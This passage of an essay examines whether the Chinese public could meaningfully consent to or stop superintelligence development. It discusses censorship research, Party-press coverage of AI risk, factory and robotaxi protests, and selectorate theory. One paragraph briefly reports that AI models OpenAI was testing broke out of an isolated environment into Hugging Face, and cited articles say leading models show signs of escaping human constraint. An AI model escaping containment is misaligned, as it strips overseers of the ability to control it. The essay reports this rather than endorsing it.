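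Qian could fairly reply that the nervousness question measures whether AI products make people nervous, while her explanation is about people who are nervous about not having them. The existing surveys can therefore neither confirm her explanation nor rule it out. Her essay also allows for some genuine enthusiasm, particularly among those who did well out of the 1990s, so even very positive answers would not refute it.

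Her argument matters for buy-in because a person who hurries to adopt AI may still want everyone to stop. An office worker who spends her evenings learning to use AI agents because her colleagues are doing it might be relieved if nobody had to. Most of these surveys would count that worker as a supporter, yet she could vote for a ban. The questions about a pause come closest to identifying people like her, and most respondents did not support one. But the students at Peking and Tsinghua are unusually likely to benefit from AI, and neither pause survey used a nationally representative sample.

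A pollster could separate the two motives by asking people whether they would use AI if nobody around them did, and whether they would want its development to stop if it stopped everywhere, including in the United States. Someone who answered no to the first question and yes to the second would be using AI out of fear. Comparing answers from Shenyang with those from south-east coastal cities would also show whether the layoffs had the effect Qian describes. But the answers might be similar in both places if the mentality has spread as widely as she believes.

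## Censorship, state media and informed consent in China

Buy-in in the full sense requires an informed public. China's government controls the press, blocks much of the foreign internet and makes websites delete what it dislikes, but Chinese people can still read that superintelligence might kill them, even in the Communist Party's own publications. The censors seem to care less about alarming ideas than about people acting on them together.

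### What the censors delete

In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found this pattern by collecting posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services soon after users published them, then checking which ones had disappeared. Censors, many of whom work for the websites, usually acted within a day and removed roughly 13% of posts overall.

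Censors mainly deleted posts about events that could bring a crowd together. They left up much harsh criticism of officials and policies, including the one-child policy. But when discussion of a protest surged, they deleted posts both for and against the government. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour spread in Zhejiang province that iodised salt protects people from radiation, and censors deleted posts about that too. The rumour was not political, but it had sent people rushing to the shops.

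This method missed posts that automatic filters blocked before publication. So in *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China* (2014), the same researchers wrote their own posts and submitted them to 100 sites, randomly varying the subject and whether the post supported the government. Posts about collective action were again much more likely to be censored, while criticizing the government made a post no more likely to be censored than supporting it. The team also set up its own social media site and asked the Chinese supplier of its software how to censor it.

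By that pattern, censors would probably leave up a post calling superintelligence suicidal and officials foolish for wanting it, but remove a call to gather outside a data centre. But these experiments are more than a decade old, and Xi Jinping's government has tightened control since. In *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) also argue that much of the criticism in the 2013 data concerned policies on which officials had invited comment. If they are right, censors would be less tolerant of a campaign against superintelligence that no official had asked for.

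### Access without curiosity

Censorship can work without being complete. In *Censored* (2018), Roberts argues that the Chinese government uses threats mainly against journalists, activists and others with an audience. Most people face only friction, which means that getting information takes a little more time, money or effort. For example, they must install special software to open a blocked foreign site. The government also uses flooding, which buries unwelcome news under other material. King, Pan and Roberts estimated in 2017 that the government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year, most of which praise China or change the subject instead of arguing with critics.

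The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested what happens when censorship becomes easy to bypass in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019). They followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months, starting in November 2015, and gave a randomly chosen group a free tool for accessing blocked sites. Nearly half of the students who received only the tool never used it, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

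Other students received the same tool and four months of encouragement to read foreign news, including small payments for answering quizzes about it. They kept reading it after the encouragement stopped. They also came to trust the government less and expect slower economic growth, and they were more likely to plan further study abroad. Their roommates picked up some of what they learned, but Chen and Yang calculated that this information spread too slowly to threaten the censorship system, even if many more people gained access.

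Lifting the blocks would therefore not be enough to inform the public. Someone would also have to persuade people that the subject was worth their time. China's state media have begun to do this for the dangers of superintelligence, in Chinese and on sites that anyone in the country can open.

### Superintelligence in the Party's press

On 9 January 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence") (Peng and Zeng, 2026). It is an interview between Peng Fei, one of the paper's commentators, and Zeng Yi, the Beijing scientist whose centre ran the pause survey. China Daily published English excerpts in February as *Superintelligence development* (2026). Zeng, who had signed the Statement, warned that superintelligence might turn out "super-malevolent" and that even a small mismatch between its goals and human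 values could be catastrophic. He expected the usual way of giving AI human values, which relies on human feedback, to fail on superintelligence. He thought it better to "slow down a bit" than to risk something irreversible.

China Daily's introduction to the excerpts mentioned an open letter that called for a temporary prohibition on superintelligence. Neither the introduction nor the excerpts mentioned public buy-in, so readers wouldn't learn that the scientists who wanted a halt also wanted the public to have a say in ending it. Bloomberg's launch-day summary left this out too, so the omission may not have been censorship. Zeng also described superintelligence as something that would develop its own consciousness. The Statement doesn't require consciousness, and a reader who thinks machines can't be conscious might dismiss the danger for the wrong reason.

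Zeng was blunter at a forum in Beijing on 4 July, where he said that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction has always existed. Guancha used the remark as the headline of its news report, *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). Later that month, AI models that OpenAI had been testing broke out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"; Zhong Yan, 2026), published on the website of the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, reported the attack and quoted the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that people lose control of AI completely. It also gave the view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that such fears project human behaviour onto machines. In September, Guancha's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) relayed at length an essay in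 which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that no laboratory had solved the problem of monitoring and aligning advanced AI.

The most authoritative warning appeared in *Qiushi* on 16 November. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), wrote that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraint. The article warned that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), usually understood as AI rapidly improving itself, AI could develop goals that people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

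This argument relies heavily on one sentence in a long article about global governance. jacquesthibs adds that some Chinese readers understand the phrase as a looser "intelligence burst", and that the article does not call for slowing down. But the editors evidently didn't regard the sentence as a slip, because Qiushi's website kept it in a much shorter version of the article published eleven days later, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?").

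Other Party writers have been more reassuring. In June Yang Jianlei (2026) wrote in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI is, the more we need what?") that panic about machines replacing humans was a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic misjudgment, and that AI was a tool of production with no mind of its own. In November Zhang Taofu (2026) wrote in a *People's Daily* commentary, *“乌镇时间”，为人工智能立心* ("'Wuzhen time': giving AI a heart"), that the "singularity" had not yet arrived and that people still held the initiative. Readers could therefore find both warnings and reassurances, though none of these writers went further towards calling for a stop than Zeng, who pleaded for going slower. The warnings may also have had little effect on the public. In late September The New York Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reported that for many Chinese people,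 predictions of an AI apocalypse feel remote and Western.

### Why officials complained of "fearmongering"

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the world should slow AI development. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and the state-run *Global Times* had already called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI (Korea Times, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*, 2026). In *Why China Will Rule AI*, Gardels (2026) takes such replies to mean that official propaganda dismisses Western warnings about losing control of AI.

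If so, the propaganda would contradict what Zhong had published in July and what Qing Yuan would publish in November. But Amodei had also written that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei had asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. Guo was answering a question about the whole essay, and the *Global Times* objected explicitly to its provisions for containing China. The simplest explanation is that Beijing disliked being contained, whatever it thinks about runaway AI.

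The replies could still leave people badly informed. Someone who read Zeng in January would know about the danger, but if he then heard about a proposed remedy only from the *Global Times*, he would think it was an American trick. To judge the proposal, he would need to read what Amodei wrote, including the parts a Chinese reader might reasonably resent.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his own list of AI's dangers the same weekend, in a magazine run by China's internet regulator. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) called it one of Beijing's clearest accounts of how it sees the risks, and noted that Chen did not mention the appeals to slow down. In the passages Gardels reproduces in English, Chen begins with "hostile forces" using deepfakes, machine-written text and automated accounts to spread political rumours.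 He then turns to cyberattacks, naming the American models Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, and to foreign espionage. Bloomberg also reports a warning that countries that lead in AI may use it to impose technology controls and monopolise standards.

All of these threats come from people using AI against China, not from an AI acting on its own. In the translation by Cowhig (2026), *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls AI a strategic industry, with innovation as its "primary driving force" and security as a baseline requirement, so he was hardly arguing for restraint. If the state tried to build superintelligence and a citizen used a chatbot to write leaflets against the project, officials could treat her as one of the rumour-spreaders Chen was worried about.

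Chinese officials worry about more than political stability. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, thinks they worry more about AI setting off a mass movement that could topple the Party than about human extinction. But he points out that Xi spoke of "loss of control" in July and that a senior official at the internet regulator later warned of "extreme loss of control".

### What chatbots may answer

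By Chen's count, more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026. Many of them will presumably ask a chatbot about superintelligence instead of looking for an article in *Qiushi*. According to the China Media Project, a research group, content standards that took effect on 1 November 2025 require companies to filter their training data and follow set methods for labelling it. Before releasing a model to the public, a company must test it with at least 2,000 questions, which it updates every month, and file the model with the Cyberspace Administration.

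The standards list 31 risks that a model's answers must avoid. Some would be familiar to developers anywhere, but the list begins with violations of "core socialist values", which include undermining national unity and social stability. An earlier technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* (2024), allowed a model to refuse no more than 5% of a set of test questions that it ought to answer, some of them about China's political system. A company therefore can't just have its chatbot refuse every political question, and has to train it to give acceptable answers as well.

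The China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised the government's work on ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model suggested some programmes, along with government-sponsored ones. When asked about democratisation in Taiwan, Zhipu's model denied that any had taken place.

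None of those questions was about superintelligence. The categories that the China Media Project describes would not obviously stop a chatbot from repeating Hinton's estimate, which *Qiushi*'s website has printed. A chatbot would probably be more guarded if asked whether the Party's leaders could be trusted with superintelligence, or how to start a petition against superintelligence, because both questions come close to "social stability". The person asking might not notice what the answer left out. Comparing chatbots would help less than comparing newspapers, because every chatbot that a Chinese company may legally offer the public has to meet the same standards.

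### Banned arguments and banned organisations

China does not ban arguments about the risks of superintelligence, since the *People's Daily* and *Qiushi* have both published them. Such a ban would defeat the requirement that the public be informed, but even without one, the Chinese public is not fully informed. People deciding on a Chinese superintelligence project would need to read criticism of that project, and the runaway AI they have read about is mostly American. Zhong, for example, blamed the Hugging Face attack on America's market-led approach to AI. The government could also end the discussion whenever it liked, most likely just after deciding to build superintelligence, when the public would need it most.

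There is better evidence that people in China cannot organise against the state's AI policy. Bequelin (2026) writes in *Shooting the Suns* that the authorities strictly control the media, universities and online content, and consistently refuse to allow independent organising. King, Pan and Roberts found that censors enforced much the same limit. "Impossible" may be too strong, because officials sometimes tolerate a protest for a while. But a national movement would need members, money, meetings and publicity, and the authorities could cut off any of them.

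A ban on organising would take away people's power to refuse, since scattered individuals can hardly make a government abandon a strategic technology. It would also leave the requirement that people can object safely largely unmet. Someone who complains about superintelligence online may come to no harm, but collecting 500 signatures is riskier. Both problems would remain even if every citizen had read and fully understood Zeng's interview.

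Official writers give the public a small role. In the *People's Daily* article *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speed up building a safe and controllable system for AI development"), published on 1 December 2026, Zhang Hongshi listed public supervision as one part of AI oversight, alongside government regulation, company responsibility and industry self-discipline. Zhang expected industry bodies to help society form a consensus on safe development, but did not suggest that the public might decide against developing something.

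A defender of the Chinese system could reply that a free press does not guarantee an informed public. American newspapers can print whatever they like about superintelligence, but most people never read it. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs explained that this is reasonable because one vote almost never decides an election, so a voter gains very little from hours of study. Gardels describes the public in open societies as confused by the many warnings about AI and helpless to act on them. The students in Chen and Yang's study mostly ignored the foreign press when they could read it free of charge. A Chinese official who reads *Qiushi* may well know more about intelligence explosions than the average American voter.

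These facts show that press freedom doesn't prove a public is informed. But whether people are informed in the sense that buy-in requires depends on what they can find out if they look, and a developer would want to hide some of the most important information. If an American company had ignored its own safety tests, a reporter could publish the leaked results without the government's permission. A Chinese reporter with the same story about a state-backed laboratory would need approval from officials who might want the project to succeed.

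## Protests against industrial projects as a public veto in China

Even without independent organisations, Chinese residents have stopped or moved large industrial projects, some worth billions of dollars, by protesting in the streets. If they can do this reliably, the Chinese public may have a de facto veto, meaning it could stop a decision in practice without a legal right to do so. The public would then have the power to refuse, which is the part of buy-in that an authoritarian ruler is least willing to grant.

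The best-known protests were against plants producing paraxylene (PX), a flammable liquid used to make polyester and plastic bottles. Chemistry World's *Twelve injured by explosion and fire caused by a leaking xylene tank* describes its toxicity as relatively low, although newspapers usually call it carcinogenic. The protesters may therefore have overestimated the risk of poisoning, but they were right to worry about fire.

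### Xiamen and Dalian

In 2007 a Taiwanese company, Xianglu, planned to build a paraxylene (PX) plant near a residential area of Xiamen, a prosperous port in the south-east. Zhao Yufen, a chemist at Xiamen University, and about a hundred other members of a national advisory body asked the government to move it. Residents spread the news by text message, and on 1 June they began a march, which they called a walk because a demonstration would have needed a permit. Over ten thousand people took part, according to Dialogue Earth. That December the city suspended the $1.48 billion project, according to Chemistry World's *As environmental awareness in China grows*.

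The company built the plant anyway, on the Gulei peninsula, about 90 kilometres from Xiamen (ChinaFile, *Petrochemical Plant Explosion Vaporizes Government Safety Assurances*). Fewer people lived there, and they were poorer, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2015), a partisan source but a plausible one on this point. An explosion in 2013 damaged several nearby buildings. A second in April 2015 injured twelve people, and The Irish Times reported that six of them needed hospital treatment. The people of Xiamen had kept a dangerous plant away from their homes, but it was built near people with less influence.

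Dalian, in the north-east, already had a working PX plant. It had started full production in June 2009, ten months before it received the required environmental approval, and the public had not complained. In August 2011 a storm broke the dyke between the plant and the sea. On 14 August about 12,000 people marched in the city centre, and the city's Party secretary, Tang Jun, addressed the crowd. Officials ordered the plant to shut immediately and promised to move it. They had already announced the move a few days before the march (Global Voices, 2011), so the shutdown order was the only new concession.

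The shutdown did not last. A day after the order, an industry source said the plant was running normally and still taking deliveries (ENN, *China's Dalian Fujia plant runs normally despite shutdown order*). *Dalian chemical plant initiates halt* (Shine) then reported that workers had stopped feeding in raw materials. By January 2012 the plant was believed to have quietly restarted, according to Plastemart's summary of a Guardian report (*Production resumed at controversial Fujia Petrochemical PX plant in Dalian*, 2012). A year later, a local official had confirmed the restart and said the plant now met certain standards, while other officials said only that plans to relocate it were in progress (Taipei Times, 2013).

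The industry had warned from the start that a permanent closure would set an awkward precedent. If Dalian's plant had to close because people lived nearby, almost every other petrochemical plant in China would have to close too, according to Plastemart's *Fear in petchem industry due to the looming closure* (2011). The protests did not end PX production in China, or even in Dalian. In 2019 another company, Hengli, opened a complex on an island in Dalian that could make about 4.5 million tonnes of PX a year, more than six times as much as the plant that drew the protests.

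### The later protests

Residents of other cities noticed what happened in Xiamen and Dalian. Censors blocked searches for "PX" and "Dalian" for weeks, but news of the Dalian march still spread and encouraged protesters elsewhere, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database.

In October 2012, after days of protest in the eastern port of Ningbo, the city government announced that it would not build a PX plant there. It also stopped preparatory work on the refinery expansion that included the plant, pending further study.

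The most violent of these protests was in Maoming, a refinery town in the southern province of Guangdong. When residents protested against a planned PX plant in March 2014, police used tear gas and batons, and several people were hurt. City officials then said they would not go ahead with the plant if most residents objected. An authoritarian government had offered something very close to a buy-in condition for a single factory, though the officials did not say how they would find out what most residents thought.

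Nuclear projects have met similar protests. In July 2013 about a thousand people marched in Jiangmen, also in Guangdong, against a 37-billion-yuan complex for processing uranium into reactor fuel. The authorities cancelled the project the next day. In August 2016 thousands of people in Lianyungang, on the east coast, protested over several nights because they had heard that their city might be chosen for a plant to reprocess spent nuclear fuel. The plant, planned with the French company Areva, would have cost more than 100 billion yuan. Within a week the city suspended its work on choosing a site.

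The central government owned the companies behind both nuclear projects, so residents can evidently stop state projects as well as those of local factory owners. However, China continued to make reactor fuel in other cities, and it has been building smaller reprocessing plants in the deserts of Gansu, where few people live near enough to object.

Protesters did best where construction had barely begun. Officials in Xiamen, Ningbo, Maoming, Jiangmen and Lianyungang could cancel projects that were still mostly plans. The Dalian plant was already operating, with customers and employees, and it reopened within months of closing.

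### Why officials give way

A chemical plant gives people a specific place to worry about. In Dalian, most residents paid the plant little attention until they saw waves breaking through its dyke. A plant also threatens everyone who lives nearby, so professors, shopkeepers and homeowners who agree on little else can oppose it together. Index on Censorship noted that the Dalian marchers had printed T-shirts and rehearsed slogans, and that the authorities tend to be more tolerant of middle-class protesters. It added that the marchers wanted the plant moved, not closed for good, which made it easier for officials to agree.

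City and county leaders in China owe their jobs to higher officials, who dislike unrest. A large protest can damage a mayor's career even if nobody can vote against him. *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (Chen, Pan and Xu 2016) tested how much such pressure matters by sending letters to 2,103 county governments through their public web forums. In each letter, an invented man asked the county for help, saying that he and his wife had lost their jobs, had a sick mother and a child at school, and had been refused *dibao*, a basic welfare payment.

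Some counties received only this letter. For the others, the researchers added one of three sentences, chosen at random. In one, the writer hinted at collective action by saying that people nearby had the same problem and would work out what they could do together. In another, the writer threatened to report the matter to higher officials, and in the third, the writer said they were a long-standing and loyal Party member.

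| Version of the letter | Counties that replied | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 32% | |
| Hint of collective action | about 42% | +10 points |
| Threat to report to higher officials | about 40% | +8 points |
| Claim of Party loyalty | about 36% | +4 points, not statistically significant |

The hint of collective action also made officials more willing to reply publicly. About 21% of counties did so for the basic letter, and the hint raised that share by about ten percentage points. The two threats had similar effects on the overall reply rate, so officials seem to worry about both crowds and their superiors. But even when the writer hinted at collective action, more than half of the counties did not reply. Chen and colleagues also measured only whether officials replied, and the man was asking for a benefit that national policy already provided. It would be much harder to get Beijing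 to abandon a technology.

The Chinese government has reasons to allow some protests. Lorentzen (2013), in *Regularizing Rioting*, argues with a formal model that a government without elections or a free press can use small economic protests to learn which groups are dangerously unhappy and which local officials are doing a bad job.

To take an example that is not from his article, suppose 10 of a country's 100 towns are angry enough to join a revolt, but the government doesn't know which ones, and satisfying a town costs 1 million yuan. If police crush every protest, no town dares to protest, so the government must either spend 100 million yuan on all the towns or risk a revolt. If protesting is safe, all 100 towns will protest to get the money. But if protesting is moderately risky, only the 10 angriest towns will think it worthwhile, and the government can satisfy them for 10 million yuan.

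Lorentzen's model predicts that protest will be most common when discontent is moderate, because the government has little to learn from protests when discontent is low, and protests could spread out of control when it is very high. The government also decides which protests to tolerate and how to respond. By this account, Chinese protesters are closer to informants than to voters with a veto, and their influence depends on the ruler finding their information useful. Protest works against a badly sited factory because a ruler who wants factories has little reason to insist on one location. It is less likely to work against a project that the ruler considers essential to national power.

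### Opposition to national policies

Chinese people have also resisted policies that weren't tied to one place. In 2009 the agriculture ministry declared two varieties of genetically modified (GM) rice safe to grow, but the government has never allowed farmers to grow them commercially. Many people distrusted GM food, and their distrust deepened in 2012, when it emerged that researchers had fed GM rice to children in Hunan province without properly informing their parents. *Public perception of genetically-modified (GM) food* (Cui and Shoemaker, 2018) surveyed 2,063 people across China and found that 47% viewed GM food negatively and 12% positively. About 14% thought GM technology was a form of bioterrorism against China.

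The GM crop case is a closer parallel to superintelligence than any of the factory protests, because the government regarded GM crops as a strategic technology. Xi Jinping said in 2013 that China should be bold in researching them but cautious in promoting them. Public opinion was one reason for caution, and another was that some officials and military writers feared depending on foreign seed companies. Research continued throughout, as did imports of GM soybeans for cooking oil and animal feed. In 2023 the government licensed companies to sell GM maize and soybean seed, but it still did not allow commercial GM rice. Public resistance probably helped to delay the planting of GM food crops by more than a decade, but it did not stop development of the technology.

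Consumers could also refuse to buy GM food, and farmers had little reason to grow rice that nobody would buy. People cannot avoid a superintelligence by buying a different product.

The end of China's "zero-COVID" policy is better evidence that protest can change a national decision. In late November 2022, after a fire killed ten people in Urumqi, which was under lockdown, crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities demanded an end to lockdowns. Some protesters called on Xi to resign. On 7 December the government dropped most of the restrictions, although the policy was closely associated with Xi.

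It is hard to know how much the protests contributed. Lockdowns were already damaging the economy and failing to stop the virus, so the government might have ended them anyway. But the protests are at least some evidence that Chinese people can influence more than where a factory goes. They also suggest that such influence may require people to experience the harm directly. Hundreds of millions of people had lived through lockdowns and did not need a scientist or a newspaper to explain the harm. Superintelligence would not affect people's lives as directly until someone had already built it.

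### The robotaxis of Wuhan

The clearest test involving AI so far has been a dispute over driverless taxis in Wuhan, a city of 14 million people. The technology company Baidu had more than 500 of them on the streets by the summer of 2024 and planned to add another 1,000 by the end of the year, according to Fortune's *China's gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024). Baidu's discounts cut some fares to about a third of the price of a premium taxi with a driver. A local taxi company published a statement complaining that technology "makes the lower class hungry" and asked for limits on where the robotaxis could operate. ThePrint reported that hashtags about robotaxis taking drivers' livelihoods reached the top of social media searches in July.

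Some drivers went further and protested in Wuhan. It is unclear how many, because censors quickly removed news of the protests, according to a Guardian report that the Greek business newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos summarised in July 2026. Beijing took no public position on the drivers' complaints at the time (MLex's *China's robotaxi ambitions prompt soul searching on job losses in Wuhan* (2024)). Baidu's fleet in the city grew to about 1,000 cars.

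The authorities acted more decisively after a technical failure. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the streets of Wuhan, some of them in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Nobody was injured, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). A few weeks later Beijing suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide, so companies could not enlarge their fleets or expand to other cities (Fortune, 2026). Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan were off the roads for several months. The Greek site Newsbeast reported that one taxi driver, Yao Xinnong, said his income had fallen by about 40% since the service started and recovered while it was suspended.

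The government was issuing permits again by late July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). The drivers had therefore gained a few better months because of a software fault, with no obvious gain from their own protests. Even the slow growth of Baidu's fleet is doubtful evidence of their influence, because The Straits Times' *China wants more robots but not fewer workers* attributes the slowdown in such projects to traffic congestion and technical faults.

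However, national policy has moved towards the drivers' concerns. Under an economic plan published in March 2026, officials must prevent large-scale unemployment, and in April a cybersecurity body drafted guidance that developers should not use AI "with the goal of replacing human employment". An analyst told The Straits Times that this was unprecedented in Chinese AI regulation. Courts have also awarded compensation to office workers whose employers replaced them with AI. These measures fit Lorentzen's argument that a government can use protest to find out who is unhappy. But officials could have learned about the problem from unemployment figures, and the measures are meant to cushion the effects of AI rather than stop it. Mint's *China's AI drive threatens the world's largest workforce* reports that the Party is increasingly concerned about workers but is also making an "all-out push"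 in AI, which it sees as almost a matter of national survival.

### Whether protest could stop superintelligence

The successful protests had several conditions in common. The robotaxi dispute met some of them, and a superintelligence project would meet few.

| Condition | PX plants | Wuhan robotaxis | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can see the hazard near their homes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
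| Better-off city residents join in | Yes | Few signs of it | Possible, but not yet |
| Local officials can give way on their own | Usually | Partly | No |
| People object before the project is running | Usually, but not in Dalian | No | Only if they hear of it in time |
| Moving the project solves the protesters' problem | Yes | For drivers in that city | No |

In the development of superintelligence, the closest equivalent to a chemical plant is a data centre. People living nearby could object to its noise or its use of electricity and water, and they might well win. But the owner could then move the work to Guizhou or Inner Mongolia, inland regions where the government already encourages companies to build data centres. Moving a PX plant from Xiamen to Gulei made Xiamen safer, but moving the training of a superintelligence that might kill everyone would leave the protesters in as much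 danger as everyone else.

Local officials could also do much less to help protesters. A mayor can cancel a factory and hope to avoid lasting trouble with his superiors, but he could hardly cancel a national AI programme. In the experiment on county governments, one effective threat was to complain to higher officials. If the Party's leaders had ordered the project, there would be nobody higher to complain to, and protesters would be challenging the leaders themselves.

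A broad coalition is easier to imagine. China has more than 7 million registered ride-hailing drivers, and one think tank estimates that 320 million people, about 44% of the workforce, will be in flexible work in 2026. If AI took work from large numbers of these workers and office workers, they could protest in many cities at once, as people did against lockdowns. That would worry Beijing far more than a dispute in Wuhan. Yet the people most likely to protest about AI would be asking for something other than a ban, and a government could meet their main demand with jobs, welfare payments or limits on dismissals and still build superintelligence.

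China's record suggests that protesters have a fairly strong veto over where a factory goes if they act early, but much less power over whether the country builds such factories. Protesters against a national technology can reasonably expect delay at most. A delay like China's ten years of hesitation over GM crops could still matter, because it would give scientists more time to work out whether superintelligence can be controlled. But the government decided when to end the delay on GM crops, without needing the public's permission.

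## Whose assent a ruler needs: selectorate theory

Protesters have little influence over a project that China's leaders consider essential, and voters have none. But no leader can run an army, a police force and two dozen ministries by himself. If the people who run them for him turned against superintelligence, he might have to abandon the project. Selectorate theory concerns how many such people a ruler needs and what he has to give them. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out at length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003).

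Selectorate theory assumes that rulers mainly want to stay in power. The selectorate (S) is everyone with a formal or practical role in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (W) is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep. According to *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001), an earlier summary of the theory, the selectorate had 198 members when Richard I of England died in 1199: 197 barons and the pope, who had to choose his successor from three candidates. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, every adult could vote, but he stayed in power through the support of the Republican Guard and a small group of kinsmen. The Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a talk on the theory, adds the example of the Saudi royal family, which has a say in who rules.

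A ruler can reward his supporters with private goods, which only they enjoy, such as contracts, jobs for relatives and protection from the law. He can also provide public goods, which benefit everyone, such as clean water and national defence.

### A worked example

Suppose a ruler has revenue of 100. He can spend it all on a water system that gives every person a benefit worth 1, or he can divide it among his winning coalition.

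With a coalition of 10, each supporter would prefer 10 in private goods to the 1 they would get from the water system. With a coalition of 10,000, the private share shrinks to 0.01, so each supporter prefers clean water. With a coalition of 100, both are worth 1 and supporters are indifferent. The number of people who need the water makes no difference. Even if 50 million people needed it, ten supporters would still prefer their 10 each. In the formal model in the University of Chicago's *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), a set of lecture slides, the leader likewise provides the public good only if its price is lower than W.

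The ruler doesn't have to hand over the full 100, though, only more than his supporters could expect from a rival. The rival also has 100 to spend and needs ten supporters, but he can't credibly promise any particular person a place among them. In the model, each member of the selectorate has a W/S chance of getting a place. If the selectorate has 20 members, a supporter who defects has a one in two chance of receiving 10, which is worth 5 on average, so the ruler must pay each of his ten supporters slightly more than 5.

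| Selectorate (S) | W/S when W = 10 | Value of the rival's best offer to each member | Ruler must spend about | Ruler keeps about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 2 | 20 | 80 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 1 | 10 | 90 |

In the last row the rival offers the water system, because a one in 100,000 chance of receiving 10 is worth almost nothing.

W/S therefore measures how replaceable a supporter is. When the ratio is low, supporters are easy to replace and cheap to keep loyal. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think this is why a ruler who cares only about staying in office would like rigged elections in which everyone can vote. Almost any Soviet citizen had a tiny chance of rising to prominence, so the leadership could quickly replace anyone disloyal.

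Superintelligence could supply both public and private goods. New medicines would be a public good if everyone could get them, while a share in controlling the system would be an extremely valuable private good. Losing control of the system would be a public harm that the ruler's supporters could not use their wealth to escape. Suppose each of the ten supporters would gain 10 from the project but values his own life at 1,000. A 1% chance that the project kills him is an expected loss of 10, which cancels the gain. So ten men who would leave 50 million people without clean water might still refuse a superintelligence that they thought had a 2% chance of killing everyone. They would have much less reason to refuse one that only put other people out of work. A small coalition that believed in the danger would have selfish reasons to care about the Statement's safety condition, but hardly any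 to care about public buy-in unless its members feared mass protest.

### Who could stop a project in China

For an autocracy, the University of Chicago slides give party members as the selectorate and the central committee as the winning coalition. In China, that would make the selectorate about 100 million people and the winning coalition about 400. But the political scientist Susan Shirk, whose 1993 study of China's economic reforms introduced the idea of a selectorate, treated the Central Committee itself as the selectorate. *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (Hanson and Gallagher, 2012) describes her account of "reciprocal accountability", in which top leaders choose the officials who sit on the Central Committee, and those officials then have some influence over the leaders. Another political scientist, Dali Yang, objected that she had neglected the military and the retired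 Party elders.

These definitions lead to very different predictions. If the selectorate is the 400 people on the Central Committee and the leader needs half of them, W/S is 0.5 and he has to give his supporters a lot to keep them loyal. If the selectorate is the whole Party and he needs only the handful of people on its top body, the Politburo Standing Committee, he can give them less because each has millions of potential replacements.

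The Central Committee looks like a weak candidate for the winning coalition. According to ChinaFile's *China: The Struggle at the Top*, its members and alternates meet once or twice a year and automatically approve the membership of the Politburo (usually twenty-odd people) and the Standing Committee (usually five to nine). Brookings (2016) counted about 160 senior officials whom Xi Jinping's leadership had purged on corruption charges by May 2016, including twenty from the Central Committee. A leader who can remove about one in twenty members does not depend on any one of them, although he may still need the rest not to unite against him.

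Unlike the Central Committee, the military leadership commands troops. In October 1976, a month after Mao Zedong's death, a few leaders, including the defence minister and the head of the leadership's guards, arrested Mao's widow and three of her allies without asking the full Committee. But generals are replaceable too. In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including a vice-chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces.

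Each group's position suggests what it might gain or lose from superintelligence:

| Group | Might gain | Might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Standing Committee | A share in controlling it; national power | Influence, if one leader controls it alone |
| Central Committee | Investment and growth for their provinces and ministries | Staff and budgets, if machines do officials' work; public order, if unemployment rises |
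| Military leadership | Better weapons and intelligence | Their commands, if machines obey the leader directly |
| Heads of AI companies | Money and access to the leader | Control of their companies |

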